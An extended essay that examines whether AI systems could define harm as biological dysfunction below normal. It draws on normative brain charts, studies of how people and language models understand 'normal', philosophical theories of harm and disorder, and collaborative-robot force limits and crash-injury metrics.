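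In *Mapping Individual Neuroanatomical Alterations to Schizophrenia Psychopathology with Normative Modeling*, Spaeth, Fraza and colleagues (2026) built their charts from 7,957 healthy people, then scored 379 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 149 healthy controls. The patients had less grey matter overall than the charts predicted, and those further below the prediction tended to have more severe symptoms. But as in earlier work, the most extreme deviations were in different places in different patients.

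The deviations distinguished patients from controls fairly well, with an *AUC* of 0.79. Given one random patient and one random control, the model would rank the patient as more likely to be ill 79 per cent of the time. Screening with this accuracy could still produce many false positives. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a cut-off that catches half of the patients also flags about 13 per cent of healthy people. In a town of 10,000 where 1 person in 100 has the illness, the test would correctly flag 50 people and wrongly flag more than 1,200.

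### Why an unusual brain need not be dysfunctional

Brain charts measure how unusual a person's brain is rather than how well it works, so an unusual reading is at best indirect evidence of dysfunction, as in Hausman's thyroid hormone example.

Some healthy people will always be at the bottom of a chart. If a chart covers 30 regions and "extreme" means the lowest 2.5 per cent, the chance that a healthy person has at least one extreme region is

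1 − 0.975³⁰ ≈ 0.53

This assumes that the regions vary independently. They actually vary together to some extent, which lowers the figure, but an AI system that treated every extreme region as a dysfunction would still find dysfunctions in many healthy people. *The average does not represent the individual* (2026) documents wide differences in white matter among healthy people.

Choosing the reference population is a further problem, which more scans don't solve. Spaeth and colleagues used healthy people, and the white-matter charts use people who are "typically developing and ageing", so someone had to decide who was healthy or typical before the computer could fit a curve. Including everybody would avoid that decision, but then a disease that became common enough would look normal, as it can on Boorse's theory.

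A low score is better evidence of dysfunction when researchers can connect it to something the brain does. The Alzheimer's part of the 2025 project tries to make this connection by testing whether people's scores are related to their results on a short test of mental abilities, and whether the scores separate 351 people whose brain tissue showed the disease from similar people without it. A defender of the biological proposal can reasonably hope for more research of this kind. But the mental tests and tissue samples connect the deviation to dysfunction, and the machine can't get that connection from the distribution of scans alone.

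### What people mean by "normal"

A language model learns the word "normal" largely from people's writing, and people don't use it purely as a statistical term. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities, such as how much television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave a "normal" amount.

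| | Average | Ideal | "Normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Sugary drinks a week | 9.67 | 3.52 | 7.30 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

The normal amount lay between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about seven expected by chance. The exceptions included how late a doctor is. Bear and Knobe had picked the quantities because they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

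The wording may also have affected the answers, because the question about the average asked how much television a person *watches*, while the other two asked about an amount *for a person to watch*, which sounds more like a request for advice. Bear and Knobe avoided this problem in a further experiment. They showed 302 people pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how good it was for hunting. They varied both the average length and the ideal length, meaning the one that got the best grades. Both influenced the length people chose when they then adjusted a picture to look like a normal stagnar, but the ideal did not bring answers closer to it when other people were asked to make the picture look like an *average* stagnar.

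Cowles and Knobe remark in *The Average Isn't Normal* that scientists compare data with the average so routinely that the practice hardly seems to need explaining. A brain researcher and a chatbot user can therefore mean different things by "normal" without noticing. A language model that learned the everyday meaning perfectly would learn a mixture of what people do and what they think they should do.

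### Averages and ideals in language models

In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar mixture in the answers of 15 language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and models from the Llama and Mistral families. Their most careful experiment uses an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the number of hours that each of 100 people spends glubbing, which averaged 45, along with a grade for each number. In one condition, more hours got better grades, and the prompt said that doctors recommend glubbing. In another, fewer hours got better grades, and the prompt said that doctors warn of health risks. They then asked GPT-4 either to give the average or to pick a sample number of hours, and repeated each request 100 times.

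| | Average reported by GPT-4 | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| More hours are better | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours are better | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| The average is best | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could work out the average, but its picks moved towards numbers with better grades. The shift was much larger when glubbing was risky. An explicit warning didn't remove the shift. When fewer hours were better and the prompt told GPT-4 not to pick numbers lower than the likely ones, its mean pick was still only about 40.

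Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked about 500 real quantities, from sugary drinks to international conflicts. They analysed 444 of these, and GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its own average for 304. When GPT-4 acted as a doctor and assigned recovery times to patients, its answers leaned towards its ideal in 26 of 35 cases, which generally meant a shorter recovery than the average it had given. A hospital that used such answers to plan discharges might send patients home too early.

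The evidence from real quantities is weaker than these totals suggest. In one run, with randomness set to zero, GPT-4 gave a sample between 2 and 4 for each of 40 quantities. It gave 3 hours of sleep a night and 4 calories a day, though its ideals were 8 hours and 2,000 calories. An answer of 3 counts as a shift towards the ideal whenever the average is above 3 and the ideal is below 3. This is true of lies told in a week and students who cheat on exams. Some of the apparent pull towards ideals may therefore come from a tendency to give small numbers. The glubbing experiment doesn't have this flaw, because the direction of the shift changed with the grades.

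Another possible explanation is that models are bad at sampling. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this weakness to the training that makes models follow instructions. Poor sampling could explain why a model's samples don't match a distribution it describes correctly. It is less obvious why poor sampling would make GPT-4 pick higher numbers when doctors recommend glubbing and lower ones when they warn against it.

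The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the pull towards ideals grew with model size and instruction training, which is a reason not to assume it has gone away. The summary does not establish where the ideals come from.

A language model's ideals may differ from people's. People in an earlier study put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at about 14 per cent, while GPT-4 put it at zero. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the quantities compared, and people did so for only one.

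### Putting "normal" into an instruction

Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to protect users' normal functioning but doesn't define "normal". Adults see friends once a week on average, say, but in the text the chatbot learned from, the ideal is three times a week. If the chatbot takes a figure between the two, twice a week, as normal, it will judge that a user who sees friends once a week is falling short, even though she is average. It might then encourage her to see friends more often without mentioning that the advice was based on an ideal.

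This is a plausible risk, but neither group of researchers tested it. Bear and Knobe studied people's judgements about everyday behaviour and an invented tool, not about organs or minds. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked models for averages, ideals and samples rather than for a "normal" amount. The closest they came was asking GPT-4 to rate how good an example of its category something was. A 55-year-old grandmother who loves casinos and rock concerts got relatively low ratings both as an ideal grandmother and as an example of one. Neither study shows how a model would apply "normal functioning" when deciding whether something is harmful.

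A developer can reduce the risk by replacing the word "normal" with a number. GPT-4 reported the average correctly whether high or low values got the better grades, so a system could show users the average and the ideal separately. For bodily measurements, it could look up a published table instead of relying on what the model has learned. Users and auditors could then check the table and the cut-off that the developer chose.

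## Are dysfunction and harm the same thing?

A developer who has chosen a comparison group, a cut-off and a published table can build a system that detects many dysfunctions. For the biological proposal to work, dysfunction must also be the same thing as harm, or at least always come with it. In fact all four combinations of the two seem to occur:

| | Harm to the person | No harm to the person |
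|---|---|---|
| **Dysfunction** | Heart failure, a broken leg | Infertility that nobody minds, perhaps organs on the reversed side of the body |
| **No dysfunction** | Theft, imprisonment, slander, ordinary grief | A haircut, an oddly shaped ear |

The proposal correctly classes heart failure as a harm and a haircut as harmless. It fails if a dysfunction can be harmless, or if people whose bodies and minds work normally can be harmed.

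### Dysfunction without harm

In *situs inversus totalis*, the organs of the chest and abdomen are a mirror image of the usual arrangement, with the heart on the right. This does no damage unless there are complications. Wakefield still sees a dysfunction, because something went wrong with the mechanism that positions the organs, which is now thought to be the rotation of tiny hairs called cilia. Boorse replies that there is no dysfunction either. If having the heart on the left doesn't help people survive or reproduce, putting it there isn't a function of the cilia. On the selected-effects account, the answer depends on whether natural selection ever favoured the usual arrangement.

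Reversed organs are therefore a counterexample only on some theories of function. Kidney donation is a counterexample that is harder to dismiss. Wakefield cites three studies that found no effect of donation on life expectancy, reproductive success or overall kidney function. Boorse nevertheless counts the missing kidney as a disorder. He points out that a diseased kidney can lose nearly half its filtering units before measurements of kidney function change, because kidneys have so much spare capacity.

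Boorse's other examples are far more common. About 10 per cent of people have a fungal foot infection at any given time, many without noticing. By the age of 20, most people have fatty streaks in their coronary arteries, the earliest stage of atherosclerosis. Like symptomless emphysema, these streaks would count as a harm if every dysfunction did. At 20 they are only a risk of harm, though calling them a harm has some plausibility, since the first outward sign of advanced atherosclerosis is often a fatal heart attack. *The harm of medical disorder as harm in the damage sense* (Limbaugh, 2019) gives the example of fused toes, which may be a dysfunction without even being a risk of harm.

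Infertility that nobody minds is probably the clearest case of dysfunction without harm, because reproduction is one of the two goals by which Boorse defines function. Maung points out that whether other conditions are harmful also depends on what people want, as with a beef allergy in a vegetarian. He discusses Lennart Nordenfelt's theory that people are healthy if they can reach the goals they need for minimal happiness, which makes infertility a problem only for those whose goals include having children. Under the biological proposal, by contrast, blocked fallopian tubes harm a woman whatever her goals are.

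A condition can also be harmless to the person who has it but dangerous to others. Mary Mallon, known as Typhoid Mary, carried typhoid bacteria for more than two decades without having typhoid fever. Wakefield counts her infection as a dysfunction that did her no harm. Boorse doubts that it was a dysfunction, because bacteria also multiply in a healthy gut, and doubts that it was harmless, because her death certificate listed her years as a carrier as a contributory cause. It is much clearer that New York harmed her by locking her up, and locking someone up doesn't have to make any organ work less well.

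### Harm without dysfunction

Theft and slander can harm people who remain healthy. Ordinary grief is painful, but it is how human minds normally respond to a death. The everyday sense of *dysfunctional*, as in "a dysfunctional marriage", can hide such cases. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* separates this sense from the biological one. Someone who loses a job or a marriage because of drinking has been harmed, but the loss doesn't show that any psychological mechanism has failed.

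A defender of the proposal could reply that such harms eventually affect functioning, as when the prisoner becomes depressed or the robbery victim stops sleeping. But then whether a victim was harmed would depend on how resilient they are. A woman who loses her job because of a slander is harmed even if she still sleeps well.

Another reply is that theft wrongs people without harming them. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi say the same of vandalism in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*. They want a narrow concept of harm because John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows a society to restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others. If offending people counted as harming them, the principle could justify restricting a great deal of speech. A narrow concept helps prevent that, but an AI system told only to avoid harm would then need a separate instruction not to steal.

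Defining harm by health also misdescribes some of the worst harms. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, doubts that a health standard captures what is harmful about rape. Rape often causes injuries and lasting psychological damage, but it would still be a terrible thing to do to someone who recovered completely, or who was unconscious and never found out.

### What philosophers of harm compare a person with

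Philosophers disagree about harm at least as much as philosophers of medicine disagree about disease. Zhou's *What Harm Means* (2026) surveys the main theoretical choices and describes significant disagreement about what counts as harm. Most leading accounts of harm give normal functioning no special role.

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that baseline may be above or below normal. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) gives a rival version, which requires the event to cause the person to be worse off than they were before. On either version, normal functioning could matter only as part of what it means to be well off.

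In Limbaugh's medical example, the counterfactual comparison gives a strange result. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart lose their rhythm. Some patients can't feel this, but blood pools in the chambers and may form clots. The weak, irregular beat can then keep the clots from leaving the heart and blocking an artery in the lungs. If a normal rhythm would then make the patient worse off in every respect, the fibrillation was, on this comparison, harmful before the clots formed but not afterwards. The biological proposal handles this case better, because the heart is working below normal the whole time.

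Shiffrin rejects comparative accounts of harm. Preventing a harm usually seems more urgent than providing a benefit of the same size, and she argues that accounts that treat harm as simply the opposite of benefit can't explain why. Her alternative, as Rabenberg describes it in *Harm* (2015), is that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes severely with their will. On this view, imprisonment is harmful but infertility that a person doesn't mind is not, which is what most people would say.

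But Rabenberg objects that mice can be harmed although they probably have no will, and that breaking a man's arm harms him even if he is too depressed to want anything. A parent who orders a child out of the mud goes against the child's will without doing harm. Shiffrin treats damage to plants and insects as harm only in an extended sense, which Rabenberg finds unconvincing because interrupting the processes of life looks like a central case of harm. Normal functioning gives better answers than Shiffrin's account for the mouse and the broken arm, but a worse one for infertility.

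Matthew Hanser treats harm as an event rather than a state. On his view, people suffer harm above all by losing a *basic good*, such as sight or the use of their limbs, which they need for almost anything else they might want from life. Basic goods overlap heavily with normal human capacities, but they are basic because they are useful for living well. Someone who has more of a basic good than is normal can therefore still be harmed by losing some of it.

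### Needs instead of norms

The account by McLeod and colleagues is closer to biology, and it applies to every organism. Their main example is the jaguar. A jaguar needs to eat, and to do so it needs the ability to hunt. On their account, an agent harms an organism by causing or prolonging either of two things:

- damage to the organism that removes, reduces or suspends a power to meet its needs, or stops it from developing one
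- surroundings in which it can't develop or fully use such a power.

Breaking a jaguar's tooth damages its body. Putting the jaguar in a zoo leaves its body intact but typically still harms it, because it can no longer hunt, even if it eats more regularly than it would in the wild. McLeod and colleagues include among human abilities the powers to judge what is just and to form a view of what makes life good. Keeping someone in ignorance could therefore harm them without affecting any organ.

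The account and the biological proposal also differ in how they treat conditions that people are born with. McLeod and colleagues hold that a painful genetic condition, though a lifelong dysfunction, is not itself a harm to the person who has it, because it never changed her. In their view, the episodes of pain it causes can harm her if they get in the way of meeting her needs.

McLeod and colleagues describe their account as non-comparative, since someone can do harm by prolonging damage without making the victim worse off than before. But "reduce" and "prolong" both seem to involve a comparison, either with the organism's earlier powers or with what would have happened otherwise. This comparison may be a strength, because accounts that consider only a person's resulting condition face difficulties.

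### Harman's standard of normal health

Elizabeth Harman comes closest to stating the biological proposal as a theory of harm. In *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), she says that to harm people is to cause them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease, disability or death. She adds in brackets that a bad state is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of the species.

A standard based on the species is useful when there is nothing else to compare a person with. In one of Harman's examples, a woman has a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives now blind. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who can see. The blind child isn't worse off than he would otherwise have been, because he would not have existed. Harman wants to say that his mother has still harmed him, and the species standard supports that claim. Whether blindness is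 bad in itself is also disputed. Brown's *Is Disability a Neutral Condition?* describes the opposing view, that disability is just another way of being different.

A separate argument supports using some idea of normality. The bioethicist John Harris tried to define a "harmed condition" without one. *Harris, harmed states, and sexed bodies* argues that this fails because whether someone is in a harmed condition sometimes depends on what is normal for their sex. For example, a woman who can't become pregnant may well be in a harmed condition, but nobody thinks a man is in one for that reason.

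Harman's standard has more difficulty when a person's condition changes. Put eyesight on an invented scale on which 10 is normal and higher is better, and consider three people:

| What happens | Eyesight before | Eyesight after | Below normal afterwards? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man with poor eyesight gets hit in a bar fight | 8 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| An accident takes away a pilot's exceptional eyesight | 14 | 10 | No | Yes |
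| An operation partly restores a patient's sight | 1 | 5 | Yes | No |

The man in the bar and the patient both end up at 5. A standard based only on how they end up has to treat them alike, although one has lost sight and the other has gained it. Under that standard, there is also nothing wrong with what happened to the pilot.

Harman discusses versions of the first and last cases. She thinks that whether the operation harms the patient depends on the details. If a laser cures the original problem but damages the nerves to the brain, the surgeon has caused a new impairment. Harman calls this a harm that the surgeon was justified in causing because it relieved a greater one. She likewise says that surgery in general harms the patient, which is why doctors should be sure it is worth it. If the surgeon instead removes part of a fatty film that was blocking the light, the patient's sight is still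 poor, but the surgeon didn't cause the impairment, so Harman isn't committed to calling this a harm.

This answer creates a problem in the bar case. If the attacker only made an existing weakness worse, he didn't cause his victim to be visually impaired either. Harman therefore adds that causing someone to be in a bad state *rather than a better one* is also a way of harming them. The attacker caused a 5 rather than an 8, while the surgeon caused a 5 rather than a 1. This gives the right verdicts, but the standard is no longer just the normal state of the species, since it also includes a comparison with the particular alternative.

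Rabenberg doesn't think Harman's account handles every partial cure. He imagines someone who has lost an arm and gets a new one from an unskilled magician. The new arm hurts when raised and often falls asleep. The magician caused a new state, having a mediocre arm, that is worse than normal, so Harman seems committed to saying the magician did harm. She could call it a justified harm, like the damage from the laser. But the magician made nothing worse for the person, so it is hard to see what needed justifying. Real prostheses and transplants raise the same question, and a hospital system that judged them only against the normal state would report a harm almost every time.

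Rabenberg uses Hanser's example of someone who starts far above normal, a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. Harman can agree that the injury is a harm, because she claims only that her conditions are sufficient for harm, not that they are necessary. But the normal state of the species can't explain why it is a harm.

Setting a different threshold doesn't help much. Shiffrin thinks a billionaire who loses some money isn't harmed. A threshold of minimal overall welfare gives that result, but it also implies that breaking the billionaire's leg is harmless if the billionaire remains well off overall. One could set separate thresholds for money, limbs and so on, but Shiffrin replies that deciding where to put them reopens the question of what harm is. Rabenberg thinks losing the money does harm the billionaire, but only slightly. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (2022),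 as McLeod and colleagues describe it, Unruh holds that a person suffers harm by being badly off or by becoming worse off than before. This covers both the genius and someone who has been in pain since birth.

### Are there harmless disorders?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about whether a condition must be harmful to count as a disorder. In *The Irrelevance of Harm for a Theory of Disease*, Muckler and Taylor (2020) argue, against Wakefield, that it need not be. They give three examples of disorders they consider harmless: a very mild case of mononucleosis (glandular fever), cowpox that protects someone from smallpox, and minor perceptual deficits such as colour blindness.

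Wakefield and Conrad (2020), in *Harm as a necessary component of the concept of medical disorder*, find harm in all of them:

- Mononucleosis makes people unable to exert themselves. That is a harm even to someone who spends the whole illness on the sofa and never notices.
- Cowpox is harmful in itself, whatever protection it gives. Limbaugh puts this by saying that it is *pro tanto* harmful, or harmful in some respect, though perhaps not all things considered.
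- People who regard colour blindness or the loss of smell as a disorder also regard it as harmful.

They add that a condition can be a disorder if it is *typically* harmful, even if it does no harm in a particular case, such as when doctors remove a tumour early. Amoretti and Lalumera describe a similar requirement in the work of Lawrie Reznek, who held that a disease must harm standard members of the species in standard circumstances.

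If Wakefield and Conrad are right, there are fewer harmless dysfunctions than there seemed to be, which helps the biological proposal. But they reach this result by widening the concept of harm to make it *dispositional*, so that it concerns what a dysfunction would typically do in a range of standard circumstances. The philosopher Neil Feit thought their reply largely successful, but objected in an online discussion of the paper that a disposition to suffer harm is not itself a harm. He also worried that if a mild or merely possible harm is enough, many of the countless dysfunctions they had first called harmless, and therefore not disorders, will become disorders after all.

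Limbaugh had already suggested putting the dispositional idea more clearly by distinguishing damage from harm. A dull knife is damaged even while it sits in a drawer. Similarly, a dysfunction can damage people by making them liable to suffer in situations where others would not, but it harms them only when they actually suffer.

Wakefield and Conrad's argument is much more convincing for abilities already lost than for risks of losing them. A man who can't speak properly after a stroke has lost an ability even when he isn't trying to speak. Someone with high blood pressure may have a stroke one day, but can still do everything he could before.

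Even for lost abilities, this reasoning can count too much as harm. If being unable to do something is harmful whether or not a person wants to do it, then infertility harms people who have never wanted children. Boorse (2024) argues in *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* that homosexuality would be harmful to all gay people by Wakefield's clarified test, and that Wakefield should drop the harm requirement. Amoretti and Lalumera also want to leave harm out of the definition of mental disorder, but they take no side on whether that definition should be value-free.

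Dropping the requirement that a disorder be harmful would make disorder easier to define. But whether or not the definition includes this requirement, the biological proposal still needs a separate argument that dysfunction is harmful.

### The missing premise

The argument from biology to harm can be set out like this:

1. An event lowered someone's functioning below normal.
2. Functioning below normal is bad for a person.
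3. So the event caused something bad for that person.

Biologists and doctors can establish the first claim once someone has chosen the comparison group and the cut-off. The second claim is the missing premise, and no measurement of organs will establish it. Boorse points out in his reply to Wakefield that combining two value-free concepts can't produce a value-laden one. If "dysfunction" and "normal" are both value-free, as naturalists hold, some further claim has to connect them with what is good or bad for people.

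Biological facts about a dysfunction can't settle whether it is bad for the person who has it. Two women might have identically blocked fallopian tubes, but one has been trying for years to have a child and the other is glad not to need contraception. A surgeon would find the same dysfunction in both, yet it seems to be bad for only one of them.

Several attempts have been made to supply the premise in another way. Chris Megone, following Aristotle, holds that a disease is whatever threatens a flourishing human life. Amoretti and Lalumera explain that flourishing, for Megone, means living rationally, which includes behaving morally and having the right desires. This makes disease bad for people by definition, but only because his standard of human life already contains fairly contested values.

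McLeod and colleagues start from needs, which looks more promising. They hold that an organism's need for water is a plain fact, and that people can be wrong about what they need. They argue that because whatever an organism needs is good for it, damage to its ability to meet its needs is bad for it. This is plausible for water, but "whatever an organism needs is good for it" is a philosophical principle, not a biological finding. Normal functioning also includes capacities, such as fertility, that people don't need in the way they need water.

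Harm might be a natural fact. *Harm and the boundaries of disease* questions the usual assumption that theories of disease based on harm must also be based on values. If someone could define harm without appealing to values, the premise might become an ordinary factual claim. But we would then have to check it case by case, and infertility would still be a counterexample unless the definition ignored what people want from their lives.

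The premise that dysfunction is harmful feels like a fact mainly because almost everyone thinks that conditions such as a broken leg are bad, so nobody notices that this is a value judgement. *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder* takes this explanation from the philosopher and psychiatrist Bill Fulford. He compares hearts with strawberries because people mostly agree on what makes a good one. He compares emotions, desires and sexuality with pictures because people agree much less about what makes these good.

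Relying on values counts against the proposal only where those values are contested. Its defenders can assume that dysfunction is harmful in cases of heart failure, blindness caused by an assault or a crushed hand, but they can't assume the same about infertility or many differences in personality and sexuality.

### What a defender can keep

The proposal is much easier to defend if causing a dysfunction is only one way of harming people. Theft, slander and imprisonment are then no longer counterexamples, because a developer can add other kinds of harm to the list. The proposal is also easier to defend if dysfunction is harmful *in some respect*, since surgery and cowpox can do some harm and still leave people better off overall.

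Sterilisation remains a problem for equating dysfunction with harm. Sterilising a man at his request does him a service, but doing it without asking him is a serious assault, although the effect on his body is the same. Arguably even the willing patient loses something, since he may change his mind, but then the possible harm depends on his future wishes. A practical rule would be to treat causing a dysfunction as harmful unless the person has freely agreed to it. This rule relies on the value of consent, which is widely accepted but isn't part of biology.

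An even safer claim is that dysfunction is good *evidence* of harm, though its strength varies. Someone whose heart pumps out only a fifth of its blood with each beat is almost certainly worse off for it. Fungus between the toes is much weaker evidence, because so many people have it without noticing. If 95 of every 100 people with one dysfunction are worse off for it, but only 5 of every 100 with another, a system that assumed harm in every case would be wrong about 5% of the first group and 95% of the second.

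To get such numbers, researchers need another way to recognise harm, such as pain, lost abilities or what patients say about their lives. So if dysfunction is evidence of harm, it can't also be the definition. It can still be a sensible reason for an AI system to stop and check, particularly when the person can't say what is wrong. Normal readings are a much worse reason for the system to conclude that it has done no harm, since a healthy person whose savings it has lost would be expected to have normal readings too.

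## How well does the definition work for bodily injury?

The biological proposal is most likely to work for machines that can hit people. In some factories, robot arms now work beside people without a fence, so engineers had to decide how hard an arm may strike or squeeze a worker. They based the limits on experiments with human bodies and expressed them as numbers that a robot can follow.

### How hard a robot may press

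The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published its first detailed rules for such robots in 2016, as a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016) distinguishes *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something, from *transient* contact, in which the body part can recoil. Each kind has limits on force and on pressure, which vary with the part of the body. The same limits appear in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance. Here are three of them:

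| Point on the body | Force limit when clamped | Pressure limit when clamped | Limits for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 newtons | 110 newtons per cm² | No higher |
| Forearm muscle | 160 newtons | 180 newtons per cm² | Twice as high |
| Back of the dominant hand | 140 newtons | 200 newtons per cm² | Twice as high |

A force of 65 newtons is about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. The robot has to stay within both limits, because a modest force can injure someone if it is applied through a narrow edge. If a gripper presses on the back of the hand with 140 newtons through an edge of half a square centimetre, the force is within its limit, but the pressure is 280 newtons per square centimetre, well above the pressure limit.

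In 2025 ISO moved most of this specification into ISO 10218-2, its main standard for installing industrial robots. The contact limits did not change, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). They are in an informative annex, so they are not formally binding. But the main text now requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures, which the 2011 edition did not, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

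### Pain as a stand-in for injury

The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. A machine pressed a probe with steadily increasing force against 29 points on each person's body, and the researchers recorded the force and pressure at which it began to hurt.

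Pain is an odd thing to measure if the aim is to prevent dysfunction, because the nerves in a squeezed finger are working normally when it starts to hurt. The limits work as a biological standard only because pain usually starts before damage does. In 12,047 measurements, the Mainz researchers saw 16 bruises and few skin irritations or abrasions.

Researchers could in principle measure the start of injury directly, but they can't injure volunteers to do it. Zanella and colleagues explain that most estimates of injury thresholds come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are poor guides to the mildest injuries in living people. So in the best-developed application of the proposal, researchers try to avoid dysfunction by measuring something else.

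### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a blow can be measured only after a robot has hit someone, so designers have to convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion by treating the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring that represents soft tissue.

The tissue is under the greatest load when it is most compressed. At that moment it stores an energy of *F*²/2*k*, where *F* is the force on it and *k* is its stiffness. This energy comes from the robot's motion. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

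*v* = (*F* / √*k*) × √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

Here *m*ᵣ is the robot's effective mass in the blow, and *m*ₕ is the mass of the body part that moves with it.

Suppose that a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms might hit someone's forearm. The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, and DGUV's measuring device represents its stiffness with a spring of 40,000 newtons per metre. For a brief impact the force limit is 320 newtons, so the robot may move at

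(320 / 200) × √(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.2 metres a second

If the arm might be trapped against a table, the calculation has to assume it can't recoil, so the term 1/*m*ₕ drops out. With the clamping limit of 160 newtons, the highest safe speed falls to about 0.25 metres a second. A robot that can tell whether an arm is trapped can therefore move about five times as fast when the arm is free.

The only information the robot needs to keep to these limits is which part of the worker's body it might hit, how fast it is moving and whether she can move away.

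### Measuring injuries after a crash

Car safety engineers have been measuring injury for longer. They usually use the *Abbreviated Injury Scale* (AIS), which dates from 1971. It classifies each injury by body region and rates its severity from 1 to 6: minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and unsurvivable. The robot force limits are meant to keep injuries below level 1. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine, which owns the scale, describes it in *About AIS* as based on anatomy and derived by consensus, which means that experts agree on the severity rankings rather than measuring them with an instrument.

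Engineers also need to predict an injury from what a crash-test dummy records. For the head, American regulators use the *Head Injury Criterion* (HIC):

HIC = the largest value of *T* × *a*^2.5

*T* is the length of some interval during the crash, in seconds, and *a* is the head's average acceleration over that interval, in multiples of gravity. In the version that considers intervals of up to 15 milliseconds, a car fails if the score exceeds 700. A steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 420, which passes, while a steady 80 g for the same time gives about 860, which fails. Because of the exponent, increasing the acceleration by a third roughly doubles the score.

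The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) goes back to experiments that tested when corpses' skulls fractured. The researchers were mainly interested in brain injury, and used fractures as a sign of it because many people who fracture their skulls are also concussed. Later work related HIC to the risk of brain injuries at level 4 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). As with pain in the robot experiments, engineers measure something convenient that correlates with the damage they want to prevent.

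### Why bodily injury suits the proposal

The definition works well for bodily injury partly because people know how these injuries happen. Too much force breaks a bone and too much pressure bruises the skin, and researchers can measure roughly how much of each it takes. Nearly everyone also agrees that such injuries are bad. The exceptions, such as surgery and boxing, usually involve consent.

The definition also works well for bodily injury because we can compare a body with its own earlier state. To tell whether a robot injured a worker's hand, we can compare the hand with how it worked a minute earlier, so the dispute over reference classes hardly arises. The same comparison works for someone whose hand was unusually strong or already weak. This supports the appeal to normal functioning less than a defender might hope, because a standard of "don't damage the body you find" would lead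 to nearly the same judgments as the biological proposal without a theory of what is normal for human beings.

The numerical limits also cover only part of the harm a robot can do. DGUV tells employers to consider psychological hazards when they assess a workplace with collaborative robots, but no force limit covers the mental strain of working beside a machine that might hit you.

### Whose bodies set the limits

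Reference classes matter again when someone has to set the limit in advance, for people the robot hasn't encountered. Pain thresholds varied widely among the Mainz volunteers. At the jaw muscle, the median person began to feel pain at a peak pressure of 66 newtons per square centimetre, but the most sensitive tenth felt it at 34 or less and the least sensitive tenth at 182 or more. Men and metal workers could take more pressure than others.

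DGUV set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' thresholds, so about three quarters of them felt pain at pressures below the limit. A robot pressing on the jaw muscle at the permitted 110 newtons per square centimetre would apply more than three times the pressure that the most sensitive tenth of volunteers could take without pain. DGUV does advise designers to keep robots away from people's heads. But it uses the third quartile for the whole body, and the experiment can't show that this is a better choice than, for example, the tenth percentile.

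A lower force limit spares more sensitive workers some pain but slows the production line. In the formula above, the permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so halving the limit halves the speed. Somebody has to decide how much speed to give up to reduce that pain. This is the same kind of trade-off as in the cut-off for osteoporosis, and it arises even though almost everyone agrees that pain and injury are bad.

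The measurements are also in doubt. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report follow-up studies in Magdeburg, in which volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones to keep them from tensing up before contact. To check their method against the one used in Mainz, they tested a control group of 11 people with the same kind of device. Pain began at much lower pressures than in Mainz for most parts of the body. They recommend a limit of 30 newtons per square centimetre for the jaw muscle instead of 110, and 70 for the palm of the dominant hand instead of 260. For the shin, the results of the two studies were nearly the same.

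Eleven people is a small sample, but the two studies differed much less on the force at which pain began than on the pressure, which suggests that they disagree because of how the researchers measured or analysed pressure. Behrens and Pliske add that a South Korean study got results like theirs. The 2025 standard nevertheless kept the old limits. ISO began work on a separate document about biomechanical thresholds in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN.

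### Children, older people and fragile bones

Both research groups tested only healthy adults. In Magdeburg, the researchers turned away volunteers above working age, and doctors excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or distort the results. These choices suit a factory, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) assumes that only "working adults" may approach the robot and that the public is kept out or restricted. The standard's published scope (ISO, 2025) excludes healthcare, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

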